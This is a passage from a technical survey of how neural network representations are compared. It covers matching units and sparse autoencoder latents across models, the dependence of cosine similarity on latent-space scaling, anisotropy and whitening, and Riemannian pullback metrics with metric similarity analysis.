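The researchers acknowledge that all this assumes the map between the two latent spaces preserves angles. Cosines change when the origin moves, so the researchers rely on the normalisation steps in common networks to centre the vectors. Uneven stretching and bending also break the assumption. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes extensions for cases where the type of transformation is unknown or few matched inputs are available. Yu and colleagues replaced the cosines with distances along the data surface.

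### Matching single units

Researchers can also match units instead of inputs. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart, so several units could share a partner. The second gave every unit its own partner while maximising the total correlation. The two methods chose the same partner for many units, but where they differed, the exclusive partner was often much less correlated with the unit.

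A possible reason is that networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace (the set of all weighted sums of some directions). If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an almost unrelated unit.

Many units had no good counterpart. The share with no correlation above 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 37 in the second, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. The networks may still have learned the same things, because a rotation can spread one unit's information over many. If a unit mixes k uncorrelated units of equal variance in equal parts, those k units together predict it exactly, but its correlation with each of them is only 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.1 for a hundred.

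Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favours using few of them. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all 256 (an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units gave an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for all 96. In the three later layers, even the prediction without a penalty was poor, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The two networks might have different features in those layers, their features might be related nonlinearly, or the fitting might have failed.

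### Matching features across language models

Language-model researchers now often match sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a hidden vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position in the list is a latent, which ideally responds to one concept. A latent's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector.

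Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained SAEs on every layer of two models of similar size but different architectures, the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent over one million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 when they compared Pythia with a copy trained from another random start, and 0.81 when they compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Much of the shortfall from 1 may therefore come from the SAEs rather than the language models. Raw neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

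High correlations mostly came from simple latents that respond to a single token. Latents for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two latents can respond to the same theme but respond more strongly to different examples. So a lower correlation doesn't always mean a worse match in meaning.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents one to one between SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. The SAEs read the same layer of the same model, so their vectors share axes and the cosines between them are meaningful. The paper counts a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents passed in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in the larger Llama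 3 8B. These figures can't be compared directly with the average of 0.81 above, because the criterion is stricter and the SAEs are of a different type, which Paulo and Belrose found to be less stable.

The unmatched latents can still span the same subspace. For example, one SAE might use the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so no pair reaches a matching threshold of 0.7.

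Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared still occupied a similar subspace in each run. This evidence is only suggestive, because the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably. These latents also contributed little to the reconstruction.

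One-to-one matching also has trouble when SAEs differ in how finely they divide features. A broad latent in one SAE may correspond to several narrower ones in another, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a latent such as "starts with L" does not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent activates instead. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore compares groups of latents and whole SAEs as well as single latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have a high cosine.

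Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether high scores for individual pairs imply a good global match. They paired latents from different language models by the correlation of their activations, then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder vectors using RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA is a relative of canonical-correlation analysis that discards directions with little variance before looking for matching ones. A set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

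The global measures also gave very different values. For one pair of layers in two Gemma models, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Random pairings scored far lower, at 0.009 and 0.0004 respectively. These results cover only the 10 to 30 per cent of pairs that remained after the researchers removed latents for punctuation and similar tokens, pairs without a shared top token, and cases where several latents had the same partner.

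## Why do angles depend on how a latent space is scaled?

Vectors from one model share axes, so comparing them avoids the rotation problem that arises between models. But their cosines still depend on the scale of each axis, which the model's task often doesn't determine.

Any angle presupposes an inner product. Each symmetric matrix G with uᵀGu > 0 for every nonzero u defines one, uᵀGv, with its own version of the cosine:

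cos_G(u, v) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) · √(vᵀGv))

The ordinary cosine is the case in which G is the identity matrix.

Recall that a network's output Wh stays the same if we change the hidden vector h to Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and the readout matrix W to WD⁻¹. But the dot product of two hidden vectors u and v becomes

(Du)·(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv = uᵀGv, with G = DᵀD

The ordinary cosine in the new coordinates therefore equals cos_G in the old ones. Both versions of the network produce the same outputs, so the outputs are no reason to prefer one inner product over the other.

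For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate with D = diag(3, 1) gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

An invertible matrix can map any two vectors that don't lie on one line to any other such pair, so it can give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. In d dimensions, it can also map any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors. With more than d vectors, the matrix can't map each one freely, because at least one is a weighted sum of the others and the matrix preserves weighted sums.

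### A recommender with free scales

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that a standard recommendation model has this freedom. The model starts from a table M with a row for each of n users and a column for each of p items, such as films. It learns two p × k matrices, A and B, and approximates M by MABᵀ. Row i of B is the vector for item i. Each row of MA is a user's vector, which is the sum of the rows of A for the items that the user chose. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors.

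Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large numbers, with a strength λ. Two versions are common, where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries:

1. ‖M − MABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖M − MABᵀ‖² + λ(‖MA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is any invertible diagonal matrix, leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged because D and D⁻¹ cancel. The first objective depends on A and B only through this product, so every D gives the same objective value.

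The second objective penalises user vectors and item vectors separately, which fixes their scale. Suppose a user's coordinate and an item's coordinate have to multiply to 4. The penalty is 2² + 2² = 8 if both are 2, but 4² + 1² = 17 if they are 4 and 1. The vectors can still be rotated or reflected together, but only in ways that leave their cosines unchanged.

The consequences are most extreme in the full-rank case, k = p. The best product under the first objective is then VSVᵀ, where V is an orthogonal matrix from the singular value decomposition of M. S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²), where σᵢ is the strength of the i-th pattern in the data. This product can be split into A = VS and B = V. The rows of V have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the table of item cosines computed from B is VVᵀ = I. Any two different films therefore have a cosine similarity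 of 0, even if nearly the same users chose both.

Another valid split, A = V and B = VS, gives the same predictions but different item cosines. Its user cosines equal those between the raw rows of M, as if the model had learned nothing about users.

Steck and colleagues also simulated a case with k far below p. They generated choices by 20,000 users among 1,000 items in 5 clusters, with each user preferring some clusters to others, and trained models with k = 50. Three moderate choices of D under the first objective produced very different maps of item cosines, and the second objective produced yet another. They compared the maps with the true clusters only by eye, so the simulation shows that the cosines are unstable but doesn't measure how much accuracy cosine similarity typically loses.

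They leave open whether the unique cosines from the second objective measure similarity well. One of their remedies is to compute cosines between the rows of MABᵀ, which do not depend on D. Another is to train the model on cosines.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found a similar freedom in two-layer linear networks. In a task where the network had to map items to their places in a hierarchy, they could arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. The dot products between hidden vectors become unique if the network also minimises the squared size of its hidden vectors and readout weights, the same kind of penalty as in the second objective above.

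They also proved that robustness to noise in the weights removes the freedom, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave consistent results. If training tends to produce networks that tolerate small errors in their weights, the scale of a hidden layer may therefore be less arbitrary than the algebra alone implies.

### Identical predictions, different neighbours

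Cain multiplied a hidden layer's vectors by an invertible matrix D and the classifier's weights by D⁻¹ in two trained networks, a small one for the Digits dataset of handwritten numerals and a convolutional one for CIFAR-10. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.133 for Digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.72 for both networks. If the two lists share m neighbours, the overlap is m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours. About 16 per cent of the ten neighbours were therefore replaced. The paper gives 28 per cent, but that is the share of the combined list that appears in only one of the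 two lists, which counts both the neighbours that left and their replacements.

The effect grew with the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch in D. At a ratio of 20, the average change in cosine for CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and 37 per cent of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, and the size of the distortion depends on the matrices Cain chose. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much scales differ between trained networks. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider the objection that training returns one network, whose angles are facts about that network. They agree, but say that anyone who generalizes from those angles must first show that the angles are stable across training runs.

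### Where the freedom is narrower

Cain's altered networks contain an extra step that computes Dh. Without it, the earlier layers would have to output Dh themselves, which a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity cannot do in general. For example, the common nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no weights in a ReLU layer can produce Dh if D is a rotation that makes some entries of Dh negative.

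Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out, for several nonlinearities, which linear changes made before the nonlinearity are equivalent to linear changes made after it. A layer with the S-shaped sigmoid function allows only reordering the units, which leaves cosines unchanged. A ReLU layer also allows multiplying each unit by its own positive number, which can change angles considerably. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, which becomes 0.95 if we triple the first unit and 0.32 if we triple the second.

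These are the changes that keep a network's function exactly the same, but separately trained networks can differ in other ways. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. A connecting map limited to reordering and positive scaling lowered accuracy by less than about 10 per cent at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map did better.

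In a transformer, the freedom to change coordinates without changing the model's output depends on which vectors the analyst reads. The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the model and to which every layer adds. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides this vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that such a stream usually allows only reordering and sign flips of its coordinates, but allows any rotation if the analyst first moves the gains into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This singles out the all-ones direction, which rules out general rotations (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Reordering, sign flips and rotations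 all leave cosine similarity unchanged.

An attention head uses the dot product of one token's query vector q and another token's key vector k to determine how strongly the first token attends to the second. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the transpose of Λ⁻¹ preserves every dot product between a query and a key but can change the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces the freedom to choose Λ but doesn't remove it.

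| Vectors | Exact freedom | Does it change cosines? |
|---|---|---|
| Purely linear hidden layer | any invertible linear map | yes |
| ReLU layer | reordering and positive scaling of units | yes |
| Sigmoid layer | reordering of units | no |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations and reflections, once the gains are moved | no |
| Keys without rotary encoding | any invertible linear map | yes |
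| Keys with rotary encoding | separate rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | yes |

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues propose a distance that avoids this problem, though they do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice. The squared distance between keys k₁ and k₂ is the average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the model's queries q, which measures how much attention scores would change if one key replaced the other.

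### Does training on the unit sphere fix the scale?

Bouhsine replies to Steck and colleagues that the training objective is at fault, and that the free scaling disappears if training requires every item vector to have length 1. The two positions overlap, because Steck and colleagues also trace the problem to the learned vectors rather than to cosine itself.

Bouhsine's proof runs as follows. Suppose a rescaling multiplies coordinate i by eᵢ > 0 and every item vector b still has length 1. Then Σeᵢ²bᵢ² = 1 and Σbᵢ² = 1, and subtracting one from the other gives

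Σ(eᵢ² − 1)bᵢ² = 0 for every item

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so Bouhsine's conclusion that each term must be zero doesn't follow. For example, the unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 still have length 1 after their first coordinates are multiplied by √1.5 and their second by √0.5, but their cosine changes from 0 to 0.5.

The proof does work if the lists of squared coordinates (b₁², …, b_k²) span the whole k-dimensional space, because then only eᵢ² = 1 satisfies all the equations. In the counterexample, both lists are (½, ½), so they span only one dimension. With thousands of items pointing in varied directions, the lists will normally span the whole space.

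Ruling out every invertible linear map except rotations and reflections takes more vectors, because G has k(k + 1)/2 free entries. For k = 768, it takes at least 295,296 vectors. A text encoder can process far more texts than that, so Bouhsine's defence is sound for typical encoders whose training normalises the output vectors.

However, normalisation doesn't remove the rotation between separately trained models, because rotating unit vectors leaves their lengths at 1. It also constrains only the vectors that training normalises, which are usually the final outputs rather than those of earlier layers.

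### Uneven spread and whitening

Even when the scale is fixed, a high cosine may reflect a direction that all vectors share. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in three early language models. This average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

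A shift of the origin can by itself produce high cosine similarity. If every vector is a common mean μ plus a deviation of length s, and the deviations are at right angles to μ and to each other, the cosine between any two vectors is ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s²). The cosine is 0.6 when ‖μ‖² is 1.5 times s², and 0.99 when ‖μ‖² is 99 times s².

Ethayarajh corrected for anisotropy by computing the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors in each layer and subtracting it from that layer's scores. This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't change which vectors in a layer rank as most similar, because every score shifts by the same amount. Subtracting the mean vector before computing cosines can change that ranking.

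Later work found the effect well beyond those three models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in character-level language models and in transformers for images and audio, so word statistics cannot be the only cause. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured anisotropy in six large language models and found about 60 times more in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next highest.

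Whether anisotropy harms a model is a separate question. Attempts to improve BERT and other transformers by reducing it have had mixed results, according to *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024). *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) suggests that concentrating variance in a few directions may even help models generalise.

Whitening is a more drastic correction than subtracting the mean. If Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the inputs, usually after centring, whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2). This gives every direction the same variance, and the dot product of u and v becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹v. An earlier stretch D then has no effect, because it also changes Σ to DΣDᵀ:

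(Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

Canonical-correlation analysis is insensitive to scale for the same reason.

Whitening fixes the scale by convention, as Cain acknowledges, and this has drawbacks. In the Digits network, variances along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, that noise then counts as much as the signal. The angles after whitening also depend on which inputs are sampled. For example, whitening d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions without centring puts every pair at right angles, much as in the full-rank recommender.

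### A causal inner product for language models

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried to derive the inner product from meaning. A language model turns a context x into a vector λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y is the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). As with queries and keys, if we apply an invertible linear map to the output vectors, a matching change to the context vectors keeps these probabilities the same. Training on the probabilities alone therefore cannot determine the angles between output vectors.

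To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show that language and gender can vary independently. They call an inner product with this property causal. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept says little about the other. This leads them to

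⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the output vectors, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it in that form to study how languages interact inside a model.

The requirement only partly determines the inner product. An inner product in d dimensions is specified by d(d + 1)/2 numbers, and the right angles fix only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues set the remaining d to the simplest values, without a principle for doing so.

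They tested the result on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king", pointed in a common direction more than differences between random words did. Under the new inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to each other, but those for related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were further from right angles.

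The right angles alone are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Golechha and colleagues, found the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where the theory does not predict it. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and whitening can add to the effect.

An intervention provided better evidence. If the inner product is right, adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ to a context vector, where γ̄ is the direction of a concept, should change that concept and leave independent ones alone. Park and colleagues did this with the male-to-female direction for the context "Long live the", and the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". Across several such contexts, adding the same direction barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

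The method applies to a model's output vectors and final context vectors, and Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to later work. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an alternative inner product for vectors that depend on the input. This inner product makes the basic units of a representation orthogonal to each other, rather than the concepts that words express.

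## What happens to straight-line comparisons when the data lie on a curved surface?

A single inner product measures lengths and angles the same way everywhere in a latent space. A nonlinear network may stretch some parts of the space more than others, so the right rule for measuring them can change from place to place. Riemannian geometry studies spaces with such changing rules.

### One inner product for each point

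If a smooth function f, such as the decoder of an autoencoder, turns a short vector z into a longer one, its outputs f(z) form a surface. The tangent space at a point on the surface is the set of directions in which a tiny step from that point stays on the surface. For a curve this is a line, and for a two-dimensional surface it is the plane that touches the surface there.

The Jacobian J(z), the table of partial derivatives of f at z, converts a tiny step u in the latent space into the step J(z)u on the surface. The dot product of two such steps is

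(Ju)·(Jv) = uᵀJᵀJv = uᵀG(z)v, with G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

The matrix G(z) is the pullback metric. It expresses, in latent coordinates, the dot product of the space that contains the surface.

If f is linear, with f(z) = Az, its Jacobian is A at every point, so G = AᵀA everywhere and one inner product suffices for the whole space. If f is nonlinear, the Jacobian changes with z. For example, f(x, y) = (x, y, x² + y²) bends the plane into a bowl, and its pullback metric has rows (1 + 4x², 4xy) and (4xy, 1 + 4y²). At the bottom of the bowl, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Their cosine is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67 at x = 1, y = 0 and −0.67 at x = 0, y = 1, so no single inner product gives all three values.

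To measure a long path γ(t), we add up its tiny steps, each with the metric that holds where the step takes place:

length = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt

The geodesic distance between two points on a curved surface is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the surface, and that path is called a geodesic. On the Earth's surface, for example, geodesics are the great-circle routes that aircraft roughly follow.

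### A circle and a spiral

On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an angle θ (in radians) are θ apart along the circle, but the chord, the straight line between them, has length 2 sin(θ/2). For small angles, the chord is shorter than the arc by a fraction of about θ²/24. The shortfall is 0.1 per cent at 10 degrees, 10 per cent at 90 degrees and 36 per cent at 180 degrees. The chord still grows whenever the arc grows, so ranking points by chord or by cosine gives the right order even at long distances, although the values are wrong.

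On a spiral, the order can be wrong too. Let the distance from the centre be r = θ/2π, so that each full turn moves the curve outward by 1. The points at θ = 4π and θ = 6π are (2, 0) and (3, 0). Their cosine is 1 and their straight-line distance is 1, but the distance along the curve is

(1/2π) ∫ √(1 + θ²) dθ ≈ 15.7, from θ = 4π to θ = 6π

The point a quarter turn after the first, at θ = 4.5π, is (0, 2.25). Its cosine similarity with (2, 0) is 0, and it is 3.0 away in a straight line and 3.3 away along the curve. Cosine similarity and straight-line distance therefore both rank the point at 6π as closer to (2, 0), although it is nearly five times as far away along the curve.

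As these examples show, straight-line distances are valid locally but can be wrong globally. On a smooth surface, the ratio of straight-line distance to geodesic distance approaches 1 as one point moves along the surface towards the other. For points far apart along the surface, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0, and the point that is nearer in a straight line can be farther along the surface. Two points count as close if the distance between them is small compared with both the surface's radius of curvature and the gap between separate parts of the surface. On this stretch of the spiral, the gap between turns, about 1, is the smaller of the two.

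In latent coordinates, the inner product defined by G(z₀) gives nearly correct lengths and angles near z₀ but may be wrong elsewhere. The ordinary dot product gives correct angles near z₀ only if G(z₀) is a multiple of the identity matrix. Even then, cosine similarity between position vectors can fail to reflect distance, because points on the same ray from the origin have a cosine of 1 however far apart they are. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes this problem.

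Geodesic distance is not always better than straight-line distance. If position along the spiral represented the date, with one turn per year, the points at 4π and 6π would be the same day in successive years. The short straight-line distance between them would then reflect their similarity in season, which the distance along the curve would not reflect.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic geometry

A surface can bend without being curved in the mathematical sense. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, give the example of a straight line drawn on a sheet of paper. If the sheet is rolled up without creasing, the line keeps its length and is still the shortest path along the paper between its ends. The rolled sheet, known as a Swiss roll, therefore has zero curvature, even though straight lines through the air cut across its layers.

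A surface's intrinsic geometry consists of the lengths and angles measured within it, and its extrinsic geometry is the way it sits in the surrounding space. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that models trained on similar data tend to share intrinsic structure but express it in different extrinsic coordinates.

The distinction also explains why a changing G(z) does not prove that a surface is curved. If we measure position on the spiral by θ, equal steps in θ cover more distance on the outer turns, so G changes. If we measure position by distance along the curve, G is 1 everywhere. The same change of coordinates makes G constant on a Swiss roll, but no coordinates make it constant on a sphere, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

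### Early evidence from generative models

Much of the early work on this geometry in neural networks concerned generative models, which produce data such as images from latent vectors. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) studied variational autoencoders in *Latent Space Oddity*. Training pushes the latent vectors of such a model towards a bell-shaped distribution around the origin, and the decoder outputs an average image μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z) for each pixel. Among the latent vectors of handwritten zeros and ones, one point was closer in straight-line distance to a point across the class boundary than to another point of its own class. The pullback metric reversed this order.

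Because the decoder is random, they used the average metric, which has two parts:

G(z) = Jμ(z)ᵀJμ(z) + Jσ(z)ᵀJσ(z)

The second part lengthens paths that leave the data and cross a gap, where the uncertainty rises. A test of the resulting distances grouped digits with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Replacing Euclidean with geodesic distance raised the F-measure, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100, from 78 to 94 for the digits 0, 1 and 2. It rose from 78 to 90 for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65 to 81 for 5, 6 and 9.

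Some of this gain may come from gaps between groups of data rather than from curvature of the image surface. Ordinary networks estimated uncertainty badly away from the data, so Arvanitidis and colleagues used a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The analyst sets how sharply it grows.

At about the same time, Shao and colleagues computed geodesics for a decoder g without an uncertainty term. Their method places a chain of points z₀, …, z_T on the straight line between two inputs in latent space. It then moves the inner points to reduce Σ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖², the sum of the squared steps in the output space. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) instead represents the path with a small neural network and adjusts the network's weights to minimize the path's length.

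Shao and colleagues tested their method on a saddle-shaped surface whose height is a² − b². They looked for a path from (a, b) = (−3, −3) to (3, −3). Keeping b constant gives a straight line in the coordinates, but on the surface this path drops from height 0 to −9 and climbs back, and is 19.5 long. A path through the centre of the saddle stays at height 0 and is 8.5 long. Curvature can therefore make a straight line in coordinates more than twice as long as necessary.

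For photographs of faces and house numbers, however, the researchers found surprisingly little curvature. Straight lines in the latent space produced image sequences very similar to those produced by geodesics. This is a reason not to assume that a deep network's latent space is strongly curved, and it suggests that one inner product may work well across the latent space of such a model. It doesn't justify using straight-line distances between the images themselves, because a straight latent path usually bends in pixel space. These results come from one kind of variational autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions, and the researchers call for tests on other architectures and data.

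### Metric similarity analysis

The pullback metric also offers a way to compare two networks. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares how two networks stretch the same set of inputs. It works as follows:

1. Describe the inputs by a few coordinates, such as the two angles that determine an object's pose. The inputs form a manifold with m dimensions.
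2. At each input p, compute each network's Jacobian from these coordinates to the hidden layer. This gives two pullback metrics, G₁(p) and G₂(p). Both are m × m matrices, even if the hidden layers have different widths.
3. Solve G₁v = λG₂v. Each solution λ is the ratio of the squared lengths that the two metrics assign to the step v.
4. Compute the spectral ratio distance, d(p) = 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), from the smallest and largest λ.
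5. Average d(p) over the manifold. The MSA similarity is 1 minus this average, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first network doubles lengths in one direction relative to the second network and preserves them in the perpendicular direction. The values of λ are then 4 and 1, so d = 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. If the first network doubles lengths in every direction, both values are 4 and d = 0.

The score does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the inputs. A change of coordinates with Jacobian B turns the metrics G₁ and G₂ into BᵀG₁B and BᵀG₂B, which leaves every λ unchanged. Rotating a hidden layer also has no effect, since (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ for an orthogonal matrix Q.

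MSA also ignores uniform scaling at each point, even if the scale factor varies between points. On a one-dimensional manifold there is only one λ, so the distance is always 0, and MSA cannot distinguish the spiral from a straight line. Likewise, a globe without its poles would have an MSA similarity of 1 with its Mercator map, which preserves angles but greatly enlarges regions near the poles. A perfect score therefore doesn't imply that geodesic distances agree.

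### A plane, a roll and a ripple

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use two constructions to show that intrinsic and extrinsic comparisons can disagree almost completely. In one of them, both coordinates x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and two functions place them in three dimensions:

flat sheet: (kπx₁, x₂, 0)
rolled sheet: (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂)

Both have the pullback metric G = diag((kπ)², 1), since the squared sine and cosine in the second Jacobian add to 1. Their MSA similarity is therefore 1. Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation and scaling, is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)) on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.80 for k = 1 and 0.99 for k = 5, so tighter rolling makes the sheets look almost unrelated.

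For k of 2 or more, the rolled sheet in this example overlaps itself, so some inputs with different vectors on the flat sheet have the same vector on the rolled one. MSA does not detect this loss of information because it compares the sheets only point by point. A Swiss roll does not overlap itself, and its similarity with the plane is also 1.

The other construction adds a very fine ripple within a flat sheet. As the ripple's amplitude shrinks, no point moves far and the Procrustes distance falls to 0. But its wavelength shrinks faster than its amplitude, so the local stretching grows more uneven and the MSA distance rises to 1. MSA is therefore reliable only if a model fitted to a representation matches its derivatives as well as its values. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that if the fit meets such a condition and neither network nearly flattens the manifold, the error in MSA is at most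 proportional to the error in the fit.

### MSA on trained networks

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's main experiment compared rich learning, in which a network starts from small weights and develops features suited to its task, with lazy learning, in which it starts from large weights and its hidden layer changes little. They trained networks with 500 hidden units to divide a disc into wedge-shaped classes, with initial weights of standard deviation 0.1 for rich learning and 10 for lazy learning. Procrustes similarity between rich and lazy networks was nearly perfect, but MSA similarity was low compared with the variation between random starts, mostly because of differences near the class boundaries.

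This difference appears to matter. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions of two angles. The hidden layers stretched space near the boundaries and compressed it elsewhere. When they withheld part of the input manifold during training, rich networks generalised to it but lazy ones did not.

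MSA's advantage over other measures is smaller than the near-perfect Procrustes scores suggest. When Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino varied the learning regime, the number of classes and the random initialization, Procrustes, RSA and a nonlinear kernel measure ranked the pairs of networks in the same order as MSA. The rank correlation with MSA was 0.8 for linear regression and 0.74 for canonical-correlation analysis. In this comparison, MSA mainly spread the scores further apart.

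In a second experiment, two models had to remember two angles, presented one after the other, and reproduce them after a delay. One was a recurrent neural network, which updates its state with a nonlinear function, and the other was a state-space model, whose updates are linear within each of its two blocks. All pairs of angles together form a torus, the surface of a ring. The recurrent network kept a similar geometry on this torus throughout the delay, while the state-space model's changed. A possible reason is that linear dynamics cannot hold a ring of stable states, so the state-space model may have stored the angles in rotating patterns.

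To compare the models, the researchers added time as a third coordinate. MSA similarities reflected both architecture and training, but under RSA a trained recurrent network was equally similar to a trained and an untrained state-space model. MSA had a rank correlation of 0.8 with RSA and 0.8 with a measure of dynamics, while RSA and the dynamics measure had a correlation of only 0.4 with each other. MSA thus combined information about geometry and dynamics, but nobody has an independent measure of how alike two models' mechanisms are.

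For Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino replaced JᵀJ with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes when its parameters change. They blended four text embeddings to form a two-dimensional manifold of prompts. The geometry changed systematically as they varied the guidance level, which controls how strictly images follow the prompt, in six steps from 1 to 8.5. The experiment shows that the method runs on a large model, but not that it predicts anything about the images.

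MSA needs coordinates for the inputs and, because it uses derivatives, access to the network's function. To apply it to brain recordings, researchers must first fit a model to densely sampled activity, whereas RSA works with sparse samples. For natural images, the full manifold is unknown and has many dimensions, so MSA can cover only small slices of it. In one test on an image classifier, the slice consisted of blends of three photographs.

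### Relative geodesic representations

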